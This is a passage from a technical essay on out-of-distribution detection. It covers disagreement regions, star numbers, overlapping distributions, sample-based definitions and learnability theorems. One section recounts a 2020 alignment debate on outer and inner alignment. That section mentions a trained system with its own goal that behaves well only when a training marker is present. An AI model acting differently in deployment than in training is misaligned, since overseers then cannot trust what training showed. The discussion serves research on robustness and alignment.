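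If the core has positive probability, an active-learning program that requests labels only inside the region will keep requesting them for a fixed share of all inputs, however many it has collected. A detector that abstains in the region would reject the same share of ordinary inputs. Hanneke states that the core has probability zero for every countable class of VC dimension 1, but that for some countable classes of VC dimension 2 there is a P under which the core has positive probability whichever function in the class is true.

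Neural networks often have this spare flexibility. In *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues (2020) note that such networks can fit arbitrary labels, which would make the version space unreasonably large. They therefore consider only networks produced by ordinary training on correct labels, and estimate disagreement from 20 networks trained from scratch. This restriction shrinks the region of disagreement and so reduces false alarms, but it may also exclude the true labelling from the version space. The networks can then agree on a wrong label, which leaves the error undetected. They did so for some inputs in all four image datasets, although less often with more training data.

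### The disagreement coefficient

The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how fast the region grows with the tolerance:

θ = sup P(DIS(V_ε)) / ε,

where the supremum is over all ε > 0. If θ is finite, the region contains at most a share θε of the draws from P. On the line, θ is 2, so keeping false alarms below 1% requires a tolerance of at most 0.5%. With all the single-point functions, the region has probability 1 even for arbitrarily small ε, so θ is infinite. (If the region is so irregular that it has no well-defined probability, *Rates of convergence in active learning* uses the smallest probability of any measurable set that contains it.)

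The coefficient depends on the true function as well as on F and P. If F contains all intervals, P is uniform on [0, 1], and the true interval has width w, then θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w. The 4 comes from the interval's two ends, each of which can move in two directions. The 1/w arises because, once the tolerance exceeds w, a sufficiently short interval anywhere outside the true one is within tolerance. For a true interval of width 0.01, a tolerance just above 1% makes every input OOD, and θ is 100.

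High-dimensional inputs do not necessarily make the region large. *Rates of convergence in active learning* considers halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with P uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. The coefficient is then between (π/4)√d and π√d. For a small colour image with d = 3,072, that is between about 44 and 174, so a tolerance of 0.1% puts at most 17.4% of P in the region. Without labels, by contrast, nearly every draw from an image-sized Gaussian counted as OOD for halfspaces.

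The coefficient is also fairly robust to errors in P. If another distribution gives every set between half and twice the probability that P does, its coefficient for the same true function is between a quarter and four times the original, so an error of this size cannot make a finite coefficient infinite.

But a very different P can, and whether one exists depends only on F. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) define the star number of a class as the largest s for which there are s points and a central function h₀ such that, for each point, some function in the class differs from h₀ at that point and at none of the others. They prove that the largest ratio of the region's probability to the tolerance, over all P, all true functions in the class and all tolerances above ε, is the smaller of the star number and 1/ε.

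Thresholds have star number 2. The central threshold can lie between two points, and moving it past either one changes only that point's label. With three points, two lie on the same side of the threshold, and it cannot pass the farther one without also passing the nearer one. The region's probability is therefore at most 2ε for every distribution P on the line, not just the one in the running example.

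Intervals have an infinite star number, and so do halfspaces in two or more dimensions. Suppose 100 points are spaced evenly around a circle, all labeled 0, and P is uniform on them. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, so some halfspace mislabels only that point and has an error of 1%. A tolerance of 1% therefore makes all 100 points OOD. With enough points, the same is true at any smaller positive tolerance.

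A small VC dimension does not rule out this problem. The VC dimension is never larger than the star number, but the class of all single-point functions has VC dimension 1 and an infinite star number. Requiring a minimum interval width helps. Hanneke and Yang show that on [0, 1], intervals at least 0.1 wide have a star number between 20 and 22, so the region contains at most 22ε of the probability under any P on [0, 1].

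### When a second distribution overlaps P

If OOD inputs are instead those that come from a second distribution, Q, the question is whether Q can produce inputs that P also produces. Zhang and colleagues state that if Q gives positive probability to the support of P, no detector can separate P from Q without error. This isn't quite right when the support is defined as a closed set. The sensor that always returns 0.2 is a counterexample. All of its readings lie in the support of P, but P gives the exact number 0.2 probability zero, so a detector that flags only that number catches every reading from the sensor and almost surely never raises a false alarm.

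One of Zhang and colleagues' own constructions is another counterexample. They let P be a standard Gaussian in the plane and obtain a second distribution by moving each draw from P onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The density of P depends only on that distance, so a density cut-off does no better than chance at detecting the moved points. The moved points all lie in the support of P, which is the whole plane, but a detector that flags points on the diagonal almost surely makes no errors.

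*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of overlap that corrects the statement. If P and Q have densities p and q with respect to a common measure μ, they overlap when μ(A) > 0, where A is the set on which both densities are positive. The distribution of the sensor stuck at 0.2 does not overlap P in this sense, because a common measure must give weight to the point 0.2, and the density of P there is zero.

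Let R be the set of inputs that a detector flags. If the detector never raises a false alarm, p must be zero almost everywhere on R, so the part of A inside R has measure zero. If it never misses a draw from Q, q must be zero almost everywhere outside R, so the part of A outside R has measure zero. If both were true, A would have measure zero, which contradicts the overlap assumption that A has positive measure.

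The same densities give the size of the unavoidable error. An input contributes its density under P to the false-alarm rate if the detector flags it, and its density under Q to the miss rate if the detector passes it. Hence

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ∫ min(p, q) dμ,

and a detector that flags inputs where q > p achieves this minimum. If Q is uniform on [0.2, 1.2] in the running example, the integral is 0.6. The best detector by this measure flags the gap and everything above 1. It raises no false alarms but misses the 60% of draws from Q that look like ordinary readings.

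For two normal distributions, the overlap is the entire line. Let P have mean 0, let Q have mean 1, and let both have standard deviation 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) equals exp(x − ½), which increases with x, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best score is x itself. The AUROC is the probability that a draw Y from Q exceeds an independent draw X from P. Since Y − X is normal with mean 1 and variance 2,

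AUROC = Pr(Y − X > 0) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No detector that receives one input at a time can do better, even if it knows both distributions exactly. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector catches only 26% of the draws from Q.

The support of Q can also lie entirely within that of P. Suppose Q is uniform on [0, 0.4], so every draw is an ordinary reading from the left interval. The density ratio of Q to P is 2 on that interval and 0 on the right one. Half the draws from P come from the right interval and rank correctly, while the other half tie with the draws from Q. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so the best possible AUROC is 0.75.

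### Disjoint sets or bounded overlap

One response is to require that OOD inputs never come from the support of P, which Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the Disjoint Supports Assumption in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also consider a stronger version in which the supports are more than some distance τ apart. They find such separation plausible when the two kinds of data have different labels or styles, or when a well-trained network maps them to different regions. If the supports are disjoint and the learner knows P, it can flag everything outside the support of P and make no errors for any permitted Q.

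Zhang and colleagues also favour disjoint supports, partly because overlap allows a wrong model of P to detect out-of-distribution points better than the true one, as in Li and colleagues' example with two normal distributions. To show this with images, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and fitted a second Glow model to 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC for detecting celebrity faces was 0.98, against 0.96 for the first. This seems a weak reason to rule out overlap, because the best score depends on Q as well as on P.

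Disjointness is also stricter than perfect detection requires. The uniform distribution on the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 fails the assumption because its support, the closed interval [0.4, 0.6], shares two points with the support of P. Yet a detector for the gap would almost surely make no errors. A uniform distribution on [0.45, 0.55] satisfies the assumption, as well as the stronger version for any τ below 0.05. The distribution from the sensor stuck at 0.2 also fails the assumption. If P has Gaussian noise, no Q satisfies it.

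Overlap can also prevent a learner from finding a good detector, as Fang and colleagues show, and it occurs in benchmarks when supposedly OOD images show objects from the training classes. The alternative to ruling out overlap is to allow it and limit the harm it causes. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, treat the test data as a mixture of P and Q without restricting their supports. In one version, a user sets the minimum share of inputs from P that the classifier must accept and the maximum share from Q that it may accept. The goal is then to minimize errors on the accepted inputs from P.

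When P and Q overlap, a classifier can't always accept as much of P and as little of Q as a user wants. For the two normal distributions with means 0 and 1, accepting 70% of P means accepting at least 32% of Q. If the user allows only 20% of Q, the classifier can accept at most 56% of P. Disjoint supports remove this conflict, but it remains if the supports are assumed to be disjoint and actually overlap.

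When the demands are compatible, Franc and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier decides which inputs to accept by using the score

s(x) = r(x) + μ q(x)/p(x),

where r(x) is the expected loss of the best prediction at x if x comes from P, and μ is now a constant that depends on the two limits. The classifier accepts inputs whose score is below a cut-off. It therefore rejects some in-distribution inputs because Q also produces them, and others because their labels are uncertain. In a synthetic test that required accepting at least 70% of P and at most 20% of Q, the density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted inputs from P. A combined score reduced it to 13.3%, and the expected loss alone could not meet the two limits.

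The disagreement definition allows the same choice. One can subtract the support of P from the region, which would remove 0.4 from the OOD set. In the class of single-point functions, this would remove every point in [0, 1]. Or one can keep the region and use θε to bound how much of P it contains.

Bounding the overlap seems better than subtracting the support, because it doesn't depend on whether a density is zero or just tiny. Suppose the sensor has the Gaussian noise considered earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Every reading is then in the support, so subtracting the support leaves no OOD readings, not even 0.5. But if the true label still changes at a reading of 0.5 and the tolerance is 1%, the disagreement region for thresholds runs from about 0.394 to 0.606, compared with 0.392 to 0.608 without noise. The region still contains 0.5, and its probability is 2% in both cases.

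## Replacing the population distribution by the training sample

The definitions so far take P as known, but whoever builds a detector has only the training sample S. The obvious substitute for P, the empirical distribution, works well for a single classifier chosen in advance. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes the training error, which is computed from the sample, from the generalization error, which is an expectation under the underlying distribution. A fixed classifier's error rate on 10,000 fresh examples estimates its true error rate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But whether an input is OOD can depend on inputs missing from the sample, or on the most extreme function in a class, and a sample can be badly misleading about both.

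### The test points judged from 99 readings

Suppose the sensor in the running example has supplied 99 labelled readings. The highest reading in the left interval is 0.392 and the lowest in the right interval is 0.608, both about average for a sample of this size. None of the readings is exactly 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or 1.2.

The support of the empirical distribution is the set of 99 readings, so all four test points and almost every new draw from P lie outside it. The support definition now has a false-alarm rate of 100%, and a larger sample doesn't help. The typical-set definition fails in the same way. Each training reading has probability 1/99, so its −log p equals the entropy, log 99, and it is typical. Every other number has probability zero and an infinite −log p. The empirical distribution has no density, so we can't apply a density cut-off without smoothing it first.

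Smoothing also fixes the support definition. If everything within 0.01 of a training reading counts as inside, about 9% of new draws fall outside at n = 99 and almost none do at n = 999, while a reading of 0.5 remains outside. With a distance of 0.12, 0.5 would be inside. The designer again has to decide how wide a gap between training readings must be for points in it to count as outside, and no sample size is large enough to recover the support of every possible P.

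The separation definition for single points does better because it needs only each detector's false-alarm rate, which can be estimated by the share of training readings that the detector flags. For threshold detectors, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with probability at least 95%, the largest error over all thresholds is at most 0.14 for 99 readings and 0.014 for 10,000. The same bound therefore applies to the error in estimated halfspace depths.

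For the disagreement definition, let V_S be the set of functions in F that label every training example correctly. If F is the set of threshold functions, V_S contains those with thresholds above 0.392 and up to 0.608, and they disagree on every number strictly between these two readings. If F contains all functions, those in V_S can give either label to any input outside S, so every input except the 99 readings is OOD.

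| Input | Outside the support? | OOD by separation (thresholds, α = 5%)? | OOD by disagreement (thresholds)? | OOD by disagreement (all functions)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1.2 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Both threshold columns give the same answers as when P was known. The other two columns record only that the input is absent from S.

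### What more readings can and cannot settle

Even with thresholds, the sample region is a little too large, because it includes the numbers from 0.392 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.608, which P regularly produces. If the part of the left interval bordering the gap has probability s, the chance that all n readings miss it is (1 − s)ⁿ. Integrating this from s = 0 to s = ½ gives the expected probability of the excess on the left, which is almost exactly 1/(n + 1). The right side contributes the same amount, so the total is about 2/(n + 1).

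| Number of readings | Expected probability under P of the disagreement region | Expected length of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.216 |
| 999 | 0.002 | 0.2016 |
| 9,999 | 0.0002 | 0.20016 |

These are averages, and for about 4% of samples of 99 readings, the region contains more than 5% of P. But the length never falls below 0.2, because P produces no readings in the gap. Unlimited data from P would remove all the false alarms but still not reveal the label of 0.5.

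*Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) describes epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more information can eliminate. The uncertainty about 0.5 is of this kind, but the information must come from outside P. Ten million more readings from P would leave the region of doubt inside the gap at 0.2. If a technician fed the machine a part that reads 0.5 and labelled the result, the region would halve. Ten such labels, each in the middle of what remains, would shrink it to 0.0002.

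Someone who sees only the readings can't be sure which kind of doubt applies to an input. If P gave the gap a probability of 1%, a sample of 99 readings would miss it 37% of the time. In that case, continuing to sample from P would eventually provide labels in the gap.

How fast the excess shrinks depends on the function class. If F has finite VC dimension, then for a large enough sample every function in V_S probably has error at most ε. The sample region then lies inside DIS(V_ε), so its probability is at most θε, where θ is the disagreement coefficient (2 for thresholds).

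This argument is useless when θ is infinite, and the sample region may then never approach the population region. This happens with the earlier class of the zero function and all intervals with a < b, when P is uniform on [0, 1] and every label is 0. The exact population region is empty, but a short interval always fits between neighbouring readings, so at every sample size the sample region contains all of [0, 1] except the readings. It matches the disagreement core instead of the exact region.

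### Telling apart two samples from the same source

The separation definition for distributions has a similar problem. Two samples of 5,000 readings each, drawn from the same continuous P, almost surely have no reading in common. If the class G contains a detector that flags every reading in the second sample and none in the first, the empirical divergence is 2, the maximum, while the true divergence is 0. A neural network that can fit arbitrary labels can likewise separate two piles of photos from one collection by memorising which photo is in which pile.

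A small class is much less prone to this. If the class consists of thresholds in both directions and each sample has 10,000 readings, two samples from the same P typically have an empirical divergence of about 0.02.

Testing a detector on held-out data shows whether it has only memorised its training inputs. A classifier two-sample test does this by mixing inputs from the two sources, training a classifier on half of them to predict the source of each, and counting its correct predictions on the other half. If P and Q are the same, the classifier can do no better than guess on inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose the held-out half contains 1,000 inputs, and a fair coin determined the source of each. Guessing would give 527 or more correct predictions a little under 5% of the time, so a count this high is evidence that the sources differ. An accuracy of 52.7% corresponds to a divergence of about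 0.11.

This test works for any classifier, however flexible, since the held-out inputs weren't used to choose it. But a poor score doesn't show that P and Q are the same. The training routine may have missed a better detector in G, or no detector in G may be able to pick up the difference. The test can therefore support a lower bound on the divergence, but not an upper bound.

An upper limit requires the sample frequencies of all detectors in G to be close to their true probabilities at once, a property called uniform convergence. One can then choose the best detector after seeing the data without being misled much by the choice. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* describes a guarantee based on the same idea. For many models and any chosen margin, some sample size brings the training error within that margin of the true error, whatever the distribution.

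Ben-David and colleagues give a bound of this kind for the divergence. If G has VC dimension d and each sample has n inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

d_G(P, Q) ≤ d̂_G + 4√[(d ln(2n) + ln(2/δ))/n],

where d̂_G is the empirical divergence between the samples. With δ = 5%, the square-root term, including the factor of 4, has these values:

| Inputs in each sample | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
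|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.13 | above 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.41 | above 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

No divergence exceeds 2, so a bound above 2 gives no information. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, each sample would need about 75 million inputs before the term fell below 2. The bound must hold for every pair of distributions, so it is loose in ordinary cases. For thresholds in both directions, with d = 2, it allows an error of 0.19 at 10,000 inputs, about eight times the typical divergence between two samples from the same source.

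Neither remedy corrects for inputs that depend on one another. Kifer and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the distribution, but they do assume that the points in a stream are generated independently. If a sensor repeats each reading 100 times, 10,000 numbers contain only 100 independent readings. A random split would also put copies of the same reading in both halves, so a classifier could do well on held-out inputs by memorising readings.

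### Outside the convex hull of the training set

A sample also has a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every example. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define a model as interpolating at inputs inside the hull and extrapolating at inputs outside it. They argue from theory and experiments on standard image collections that, above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

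Defining x as out-of-distribution when it lies outside the convex hull of the training examples is the sample version of an earlier definition. Some halfspace contains x and none of the training examples exactly when x lies outside their hull, so being outside the hull is the same as having an estimated halfspace depth of zero.

In one dimension, the convex hull of the training sample is the interval from the lowest reading to the highest. A new draw from P falls outside it only if it is a new minimum or maximum, which happens with probability 2/(n + 1) for a sample of n readings, or 2% when n = 99. The hull also contains 0.5, the point whose label is most in doubt, so a threshold classifier would count as interpolating there.

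The first of these results changes completely in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian, a new draw x can be inside the convex hull of the training sample only if some training point extends at least as far as x in the direction of x. In d dimensions, the probability that a given training point does so is less than 2^(−d/2). With d = 100 and a million training points, the chance that a new draw falls inside the hull is less than one in a billion. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the chance is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ even with a billion training points.

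Lying outside the hull doesn't make the new points OOD for the population. They come from P, as the training points did, and nearly every training point also lies outside the hull of the others. A detector that flagged everything outside the hull would have a false-alarm rate close to 100%. In the Gaussian case, the new points are also in the support, and nearly all of them are typical. The result shows that the hull of a sample of realistic size contains almost none of the probability of a high-dimensional distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this notion of extrapolation is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes.

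The result depends on the shape of the region as well as the number of dimensions. Suppose the region is instead the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the sample. Each coordinate of a new Gaussian draw falls outside the sample's range with probability 2/(n + 1). With 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, the draw falls outside the box only about 12% of the time. A box limits each coordinate separately, whereas a halfspace can separate a point from the sample by a combination of coordinates.

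### The population behind a curated dataset

Held-out data and uniform convergence both concern the distribution that produced S. It is fairly clear what drawing another example from that distribution would mean when S consists of readings from a sensor on a production line, but much less clear when S is a collection of images that people selected.

The training set of CIFAR-10, for example, contains exactly 5,000 images in each of its ten categories. If someone drew 50,000 images independently from a population in which the categories were equally common, the chance of exactly equal counts would be about 2 in 10²⁰. At best, then, the dataset is ten separate samples of a fixed size. The 5,000 cat photos also don't determine which population they were sampled from. It might be all photos of cats, the photos that a search engine returned for the collectors' queries, or only those that the people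 checking the images accepted. Splitting the collection at random gives test images that represent the collection, but no evidence about a wider population.

The choice of population can determine whether an input is OOD. Shafaei and colleagues ask whether an input belongs to the population distribution of the training data. They note that a new viewpoint of a familiar object violates the assumption of identical distributions but is not necessarily novel. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* instead defines OOD relative to the intended distribution of images that the classifier will receive in use, so a bird on snow counts as in-distribution. A tree without a bird and a photo too dark or blurry to label are both OOD.

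Formally, the support of the intended distribution properly contains that of the training distribution, and the intended set consists of the images whose probability under the intended distribution exceeds some ε. Nobody has a sample from the intended distribution, so the method uses the training images. It extracts the part of each image relevant to the label, such as the bird, and uses the extracted parts to estimate the intended distribution. A test image counts as OOD if its relevant part is too different from those of the training images.

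The method comes with a theorem that if the extracted parts have a distribution within δ of the intended one, the estimate also comes within δ of it as n grows. More training data therefore removes the sampling error but not δ, and S isn't enough to determine δ. Even when δ is small, the distributions may be very different, because the theorem defines distance as the largest difference in the probability of any single image. For example, two distributions that are each uniform over a million images, with no image in common, are only 10⁻⁶ apart.

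The experiments support the idea better than the theorem does. In one test, the training classes were waterbirds and landbirds, and the OOD images showed water or land without birds. Five existing detectors detected 23% to 42% of these images, while the new method detected 99%. In another test, the classes were grey and non-grey hair, and the OOD images showed bald men. The existing detectors detected 16% to 29% of these, and the new method detected 74%. The gain depends on a segmentation network that labels each pixel as background or as part of an object. The information that backgrounds don't matter therefore comes from the designers' choice of what to extract, and P alone could not have supplied it.

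However, choosing a wider population doesn't supply the missing labels. Suppose the intended distribution for the sensor is uniform on [0, 1]. The reading 0.5 is then in-distribution under the intended distribution, and the buyer can reasonably expect a correct answer for it. But the training readings still leave its label open, so the disagreement definition based on S still flags it. Both verdicts are useful, because together they identify an input that the classifier should handle but whose label the training data don't determine.

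### The limit of infinite data

Anyone who tries to avoid these problems by assuming infinite data must also specify where the data come from. This point was central to a 2020 exchange among AI alignment researchers who were trying to define outer alignment, which is roughly the question of whether a training objective rewards what people actually want. Inner alignment, in its original sense, is the question of whether a trained system that pursues a goal of its own has the goal that the objective was meant to instil.

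In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth (2020) argued that outer alignment requires every system that performs well in training to perform well in deployment. If even one does not, the problem lies in the combination of the objective and the training environment. Wentworth's example treats evolution as training for reproductive fitness. Wanting birth control did not reduce fitness in the ancestral environment, where birth control did not exist, so better optimization in that environment would not have removed the desire.

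Richard Ngo objected in the comments that training can never match deployment exactly, so in practice this definition would make every problem an outer alignment problem. Another commenter gave the extreme case of adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. Even this would cause an outer alignment failure, because a system might behave well only when it saw the 0. The extra digit plays the same role as the top-left pixel in the photos of cats and dogs.

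Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, wanted outer alignment to concern only the objective. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned, meaning roughly that they are trying to do what people want. Wentworth replied that infinite data from the training distribution does not help if deployment has a different distribution. He is right in the example on the line, where the thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 both have zero error on unlimited data from P but classify 0.5 differently.

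Hubinger explained that "infinite data" was meant to include deployment data. If the sensor ever produces 0.5 in use, the data then include the label for that value, and the threshold at 0.55 is no longer optimal. Under this interpretation, the objective of predicting the correct label is outer aligned, and a classifier that learns the wrong threshold from P has a robustness failure. Under Wentworth's original definition, the same mistake is an outer alignment failure, because a classifier with perfect training performance can make it.

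Wentworth objected that the mixture of training and deployment data was still unspecified. Training data could make up 25% of it or 98%, and the optimal system might differ. Even with infinitely many deployment examples, their share of the total could fall to zero, and the optimum would then be the same as for training data alone. Hubinger answered that the proportions shouldn't matter in supervised learning, since a perfect model must be optimal on every data point, however rare.

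That answer works only if an input determines its label. Wentworth's counterexample was a medical scan that contains too little information to show for certain whether the patient has cancer. Suppose a particular scan is equally common in training and deployment, but 30% of patients with that scan have cancer in the training data and 70% do in deployment. In a mixture with 98% training data, about 31% of these patients have cancer, so the better answer is "no cancer". With 25% training data, 60% have it, so the better answer is "cancer".

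Both positions are defensible, but in different settings. Where a fixed rule f* determines every label, as in the running example, Hubinger's definition gives a clear answer from a list of the inputs, regardless of their frequencies. Where labels are partly random, defining the phrase also requires a distribution. Wentworth later added an update accepting that outer alignment could be defined to exclude generalization errors, and treated avoiding those errors as a separate condition for alignment.

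Rohin Shah objected to Hubinger's definition on practical grounds, because arguing that an objective satisfies it requires considering every situation that could arise. Shah preferred to define outer alignment by behaviour on the training distribution, which is easier to check, and to leave all other situations to inner alignment.

Hubinger's post specifies in a footnote that the model must have optimal loss on all the data points it ever encounters. Ngo pointed out that this set is finite, so a model could satisfy the condition by memorising the answers. Hubinger replied that requiring optimal loss on all the inputs the model could ever encounter is stronger than necessary and harder to define, since that set depends on what might have happened. The footnote therefore replaces an unspecified population with another finite sample, consisting of every input the model will ever encounter, which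 nobody can collect before deployment.

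## Assumptions under which out-of-distribution inputs can be learned from training data

A detector that must work from the first day of deployment can learn only from S, which contains no samples from any out-distribution. *GradPCA* (2025), which presents a detection method for neural networks, proves that for any detector and any P, some out-distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. On the line, a detector that flags everything outside the two intervals never raises a false alarm, but it also detects nothing from Q if Q is uniform on [0, 0.4]. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about which out-distributions the detector may face.

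### Learning from one side of the problem

Fang and colleagues study a learner that is given a collection of possible pairs (P, Q) but not told which one applies. It receives n labelled examples from P and none from Q, and returns a function from a fixed class. In the full problem, this function flags OOD inputs and classifies the rest. With a single training class, the only task is detection, which is enough to show the main difficulties.

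Let G be the class of detectors and ρ the share of test inputs that come from Q. The risk of a detector g is

(1 − ρ) P(g = 1) + ρ Q(g = 0),

the false-alarm rate and the miss rate weighted by how often each kind of input arrives. Detection is learnable if some learner's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in G as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. Nobody tells the learner ρ, so it must manage this for every ρ at once. Unlike in PQ learning, it sees no test inputs.

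The distribution of S doesn't depend on ρ, so neither do the learner's average false-alarm rate and average miss rate. Plotted against ρ, its expected risk is a straight line. If this risk approaches the lowest risk in G for every ρ, then the lowest risk must be a straight line too:

lowest risk = (1 − ρ) × lowest false-alarm rate + ρ × lowest miss rate.

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. They show that it holds exactly when, for any positive margin, a single detector in G comes within that margin of both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate. For a collection with only one P and one Q, the condition is also sufficient, because the pair is fixed in advance and the learner can ignore the data and return a detector that suits both.

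### How overlap breaks the linear condition

Suppose P is the distribution in the running example, Q is uniform on [0.2, 1.2], and G contains every detector. Flagging nothing gives a false-alarm rate of zero, and flagging everything gives a miss rate of zero, so the linear condition requires the lowest risk to be zero for every ρ. But readings in [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] can come from either distribution. The best detector passes them when ρ is below 5/9 and flags them when ρ is above it. The lowest risk rises from 0 to 1/3 at ρ = 5/9, then falls back to 0, which violates the condition. A learner would need to know ρ to choose correctly, but S contains no information about it.

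Fang and colleagues prove that the condition fails in this way whenever P and Q overlap and G can bring each of the two error rates, taken separately, down to zero. G meets the second requirement if it contains a detector that flags nothing and one that flags everything, so the lemma covers most classes anyone would use. Garov and Chaudhuri instead assume that the learner knows ρ, and point out that detection is then possible for some overlapping pairs. This assumption helps only designers who can predict how often out-of-distribution inputs will arrive.

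AUROC doesn't depend on ρ, but not knowing Q causes a similar conflict. Let P be a standard normal distribution and let Q be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 1 or −1. The best AUROC is 0.76 in both cases, but reaching it requires ranking higher numbers as more suspicious when the mean is 1 and lower numbers when it is −1. Against an equal mixture of the two Qs, the best score is the distance from zero, which has an AUROC of 0.64, so no ranking can reach 0.76 against both. Fang and colleagues turn such conflicts into a second linear condition, for AUROC, and derive similar impossibility results from it.

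With several training classes, overlap also means that combining the best detector with the best classifier may not give the best system. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example in which two equally common classes and Q are all uniform on [0, 1], and 40% of test inputs come from Q. The best detector accepts every input, since each is more likely to come from P. The classifier can then do no better than chance at separating the two classes, so the combined system is wrong on 70% of inputs, compared with 60% if it rejected them all. They show that one can learn the two tasks separately and combine the results if the supports are disjoint.

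Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable for all possible pairs of P and Q unless all the detectors in G are the same. Suppose two detectors in G disagree about some input x, and let P and Q both return x every time. One of these detectors never raises a false alarm and the other never misses an out-of-distribution input, but no detector does both. This is hardly a fair test because P equals Q, so a natural next step is to assume that P and Q do not overlap.

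### Disjoint supports with a limited class of detectors

Suppose each detector in G passes one interval and flags everything else. Under P, inputs are 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and under Q they are always 0.5. The supports are disjoint, but any interval that contains 0.2 and 0.8 also contains 0.5. With ρ = ½, the lowest risk is 0.25, which a detector can achieve by passing 0.2 and flagging 0.8. Either type of error can be eliminated separately, false alarms with a wide interval and misses with a narrow one, so the linear condition fails again.

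Fang and colleagues extend this to every class of finite VC dimension that can flag any given input and has detectors that pass arbitrarily many inputs. The proof takes a set of points, larger than the VC dimension, that some detector passes in full. The class can't divide these points into passed and flagged in every possible way, so at least one division is missing. Let P be uniform on the points that the missing division passes, and let Q always return one of the others. For each such Q, some detector flags its point. But Q is unknown during training, so the learner would have to flag all the other points while passing those of P, which no detector in the class does.

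A much larger class can succeed if the number of possible inputs is finite. Suppose G contains the detector that passes everything and, for each input, at least one detector that flags it. Detection is then learnable for disjoint supports exactly when G contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. With such a class, a learner can pass only the inputs it has seen in S. Because the supports are disjoint, it never misses an input from Q. An input with probability p under P is absent from S but appears in the next draw with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en). With N possible inputs, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most N/(en).

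For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes detection learnable for disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible small colour images, and the bound above is uninformative until the training set is about that large, so the theorem seems to give little reason for confidence in real networks.

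A class of finite VC dimension can be enough if Q fills the space that P leaves empty. The theorem here assumes that G contains a perfect detector for every pair, that the input space has finite volume, and that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b throughout the input space. One learner that works takes the detectors that pass all of S and picks one that passes the smallest volume. On [0, 1], with Q uniform on the gap, b can be 2.5. If each detector flags a single interval, the learner flags the longest interval without a training reading, such as the one between 0.392 and 0.608 in the sample of 99 readings. In general, if the chosen detector has a false-alarm rate of ε, its miss rate is at most b²ε. The density bound matters because it rules out narrow holes. With b = 2.5, Q must fill a length of at least 0.2, so in a large sample the learner won't flag a chance space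 between neighbouring readings instead.

### When the possible in-distributions form a finite list

The linear condition applies to one out-distribution at a time. Fang and colleagues also define a stronger compatibility condition. For each P in the collection and any positive margin, a single detector in G must come within that margin of both the lowest false-alarm rate for P and the lowest miss rate for each Q that the collection pairs with P.

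Suppose the collection pairs P with two out-distributions on the real line, one uniform on [0.45, 0.55] and the other uniform on [1.1, 1.3]. If each detector in G flags a single interval, G contains a perfect detector for each out-distribution, so the linear condition holds for both pairs. But any interval that covers both out-distributions also flags the right half of P, so compatibility fails.

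If the collection contains finitely many in-distributions and the input space is bounded, compatibility is necessary and sufficient for learnability. It is sufficient because the learner can tell from a large sample which P in the collection produced it, and then return the detector prepared for that P. The excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

The theorem requires a list of candidate distributions, drawn up in advance, that includes the true one. Fang and colleagues argue that this setting fits practice because researchers have only finitely many training datasets, but they count datasets rather than the distributions that might have produced them. A single set of 99 sensor readings is consistent with infinitely many distributions.

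### Accepting only what no out-distribution could produce

Garov and Chaudhuri allow infinitely many in-distributions but relax the problem in other ways. They focus on collections in which every pair has a perfect detector, and they let the learner return any set of inputs to accept. Knowing ρ then makes no difference, because if the risk is near zero at any one ρ strictly between 0 and 1, both error rates must be near zero too.

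Learning can be uniform or non-uniform. A uniform learner must use a sample size that is fixed in advance for each target accuracy and confidence and works for every pair. A non-uniform learner may decide when to stop collecting data, provided that it stops with probability 1, so a complicated P can require more data than a simple one.

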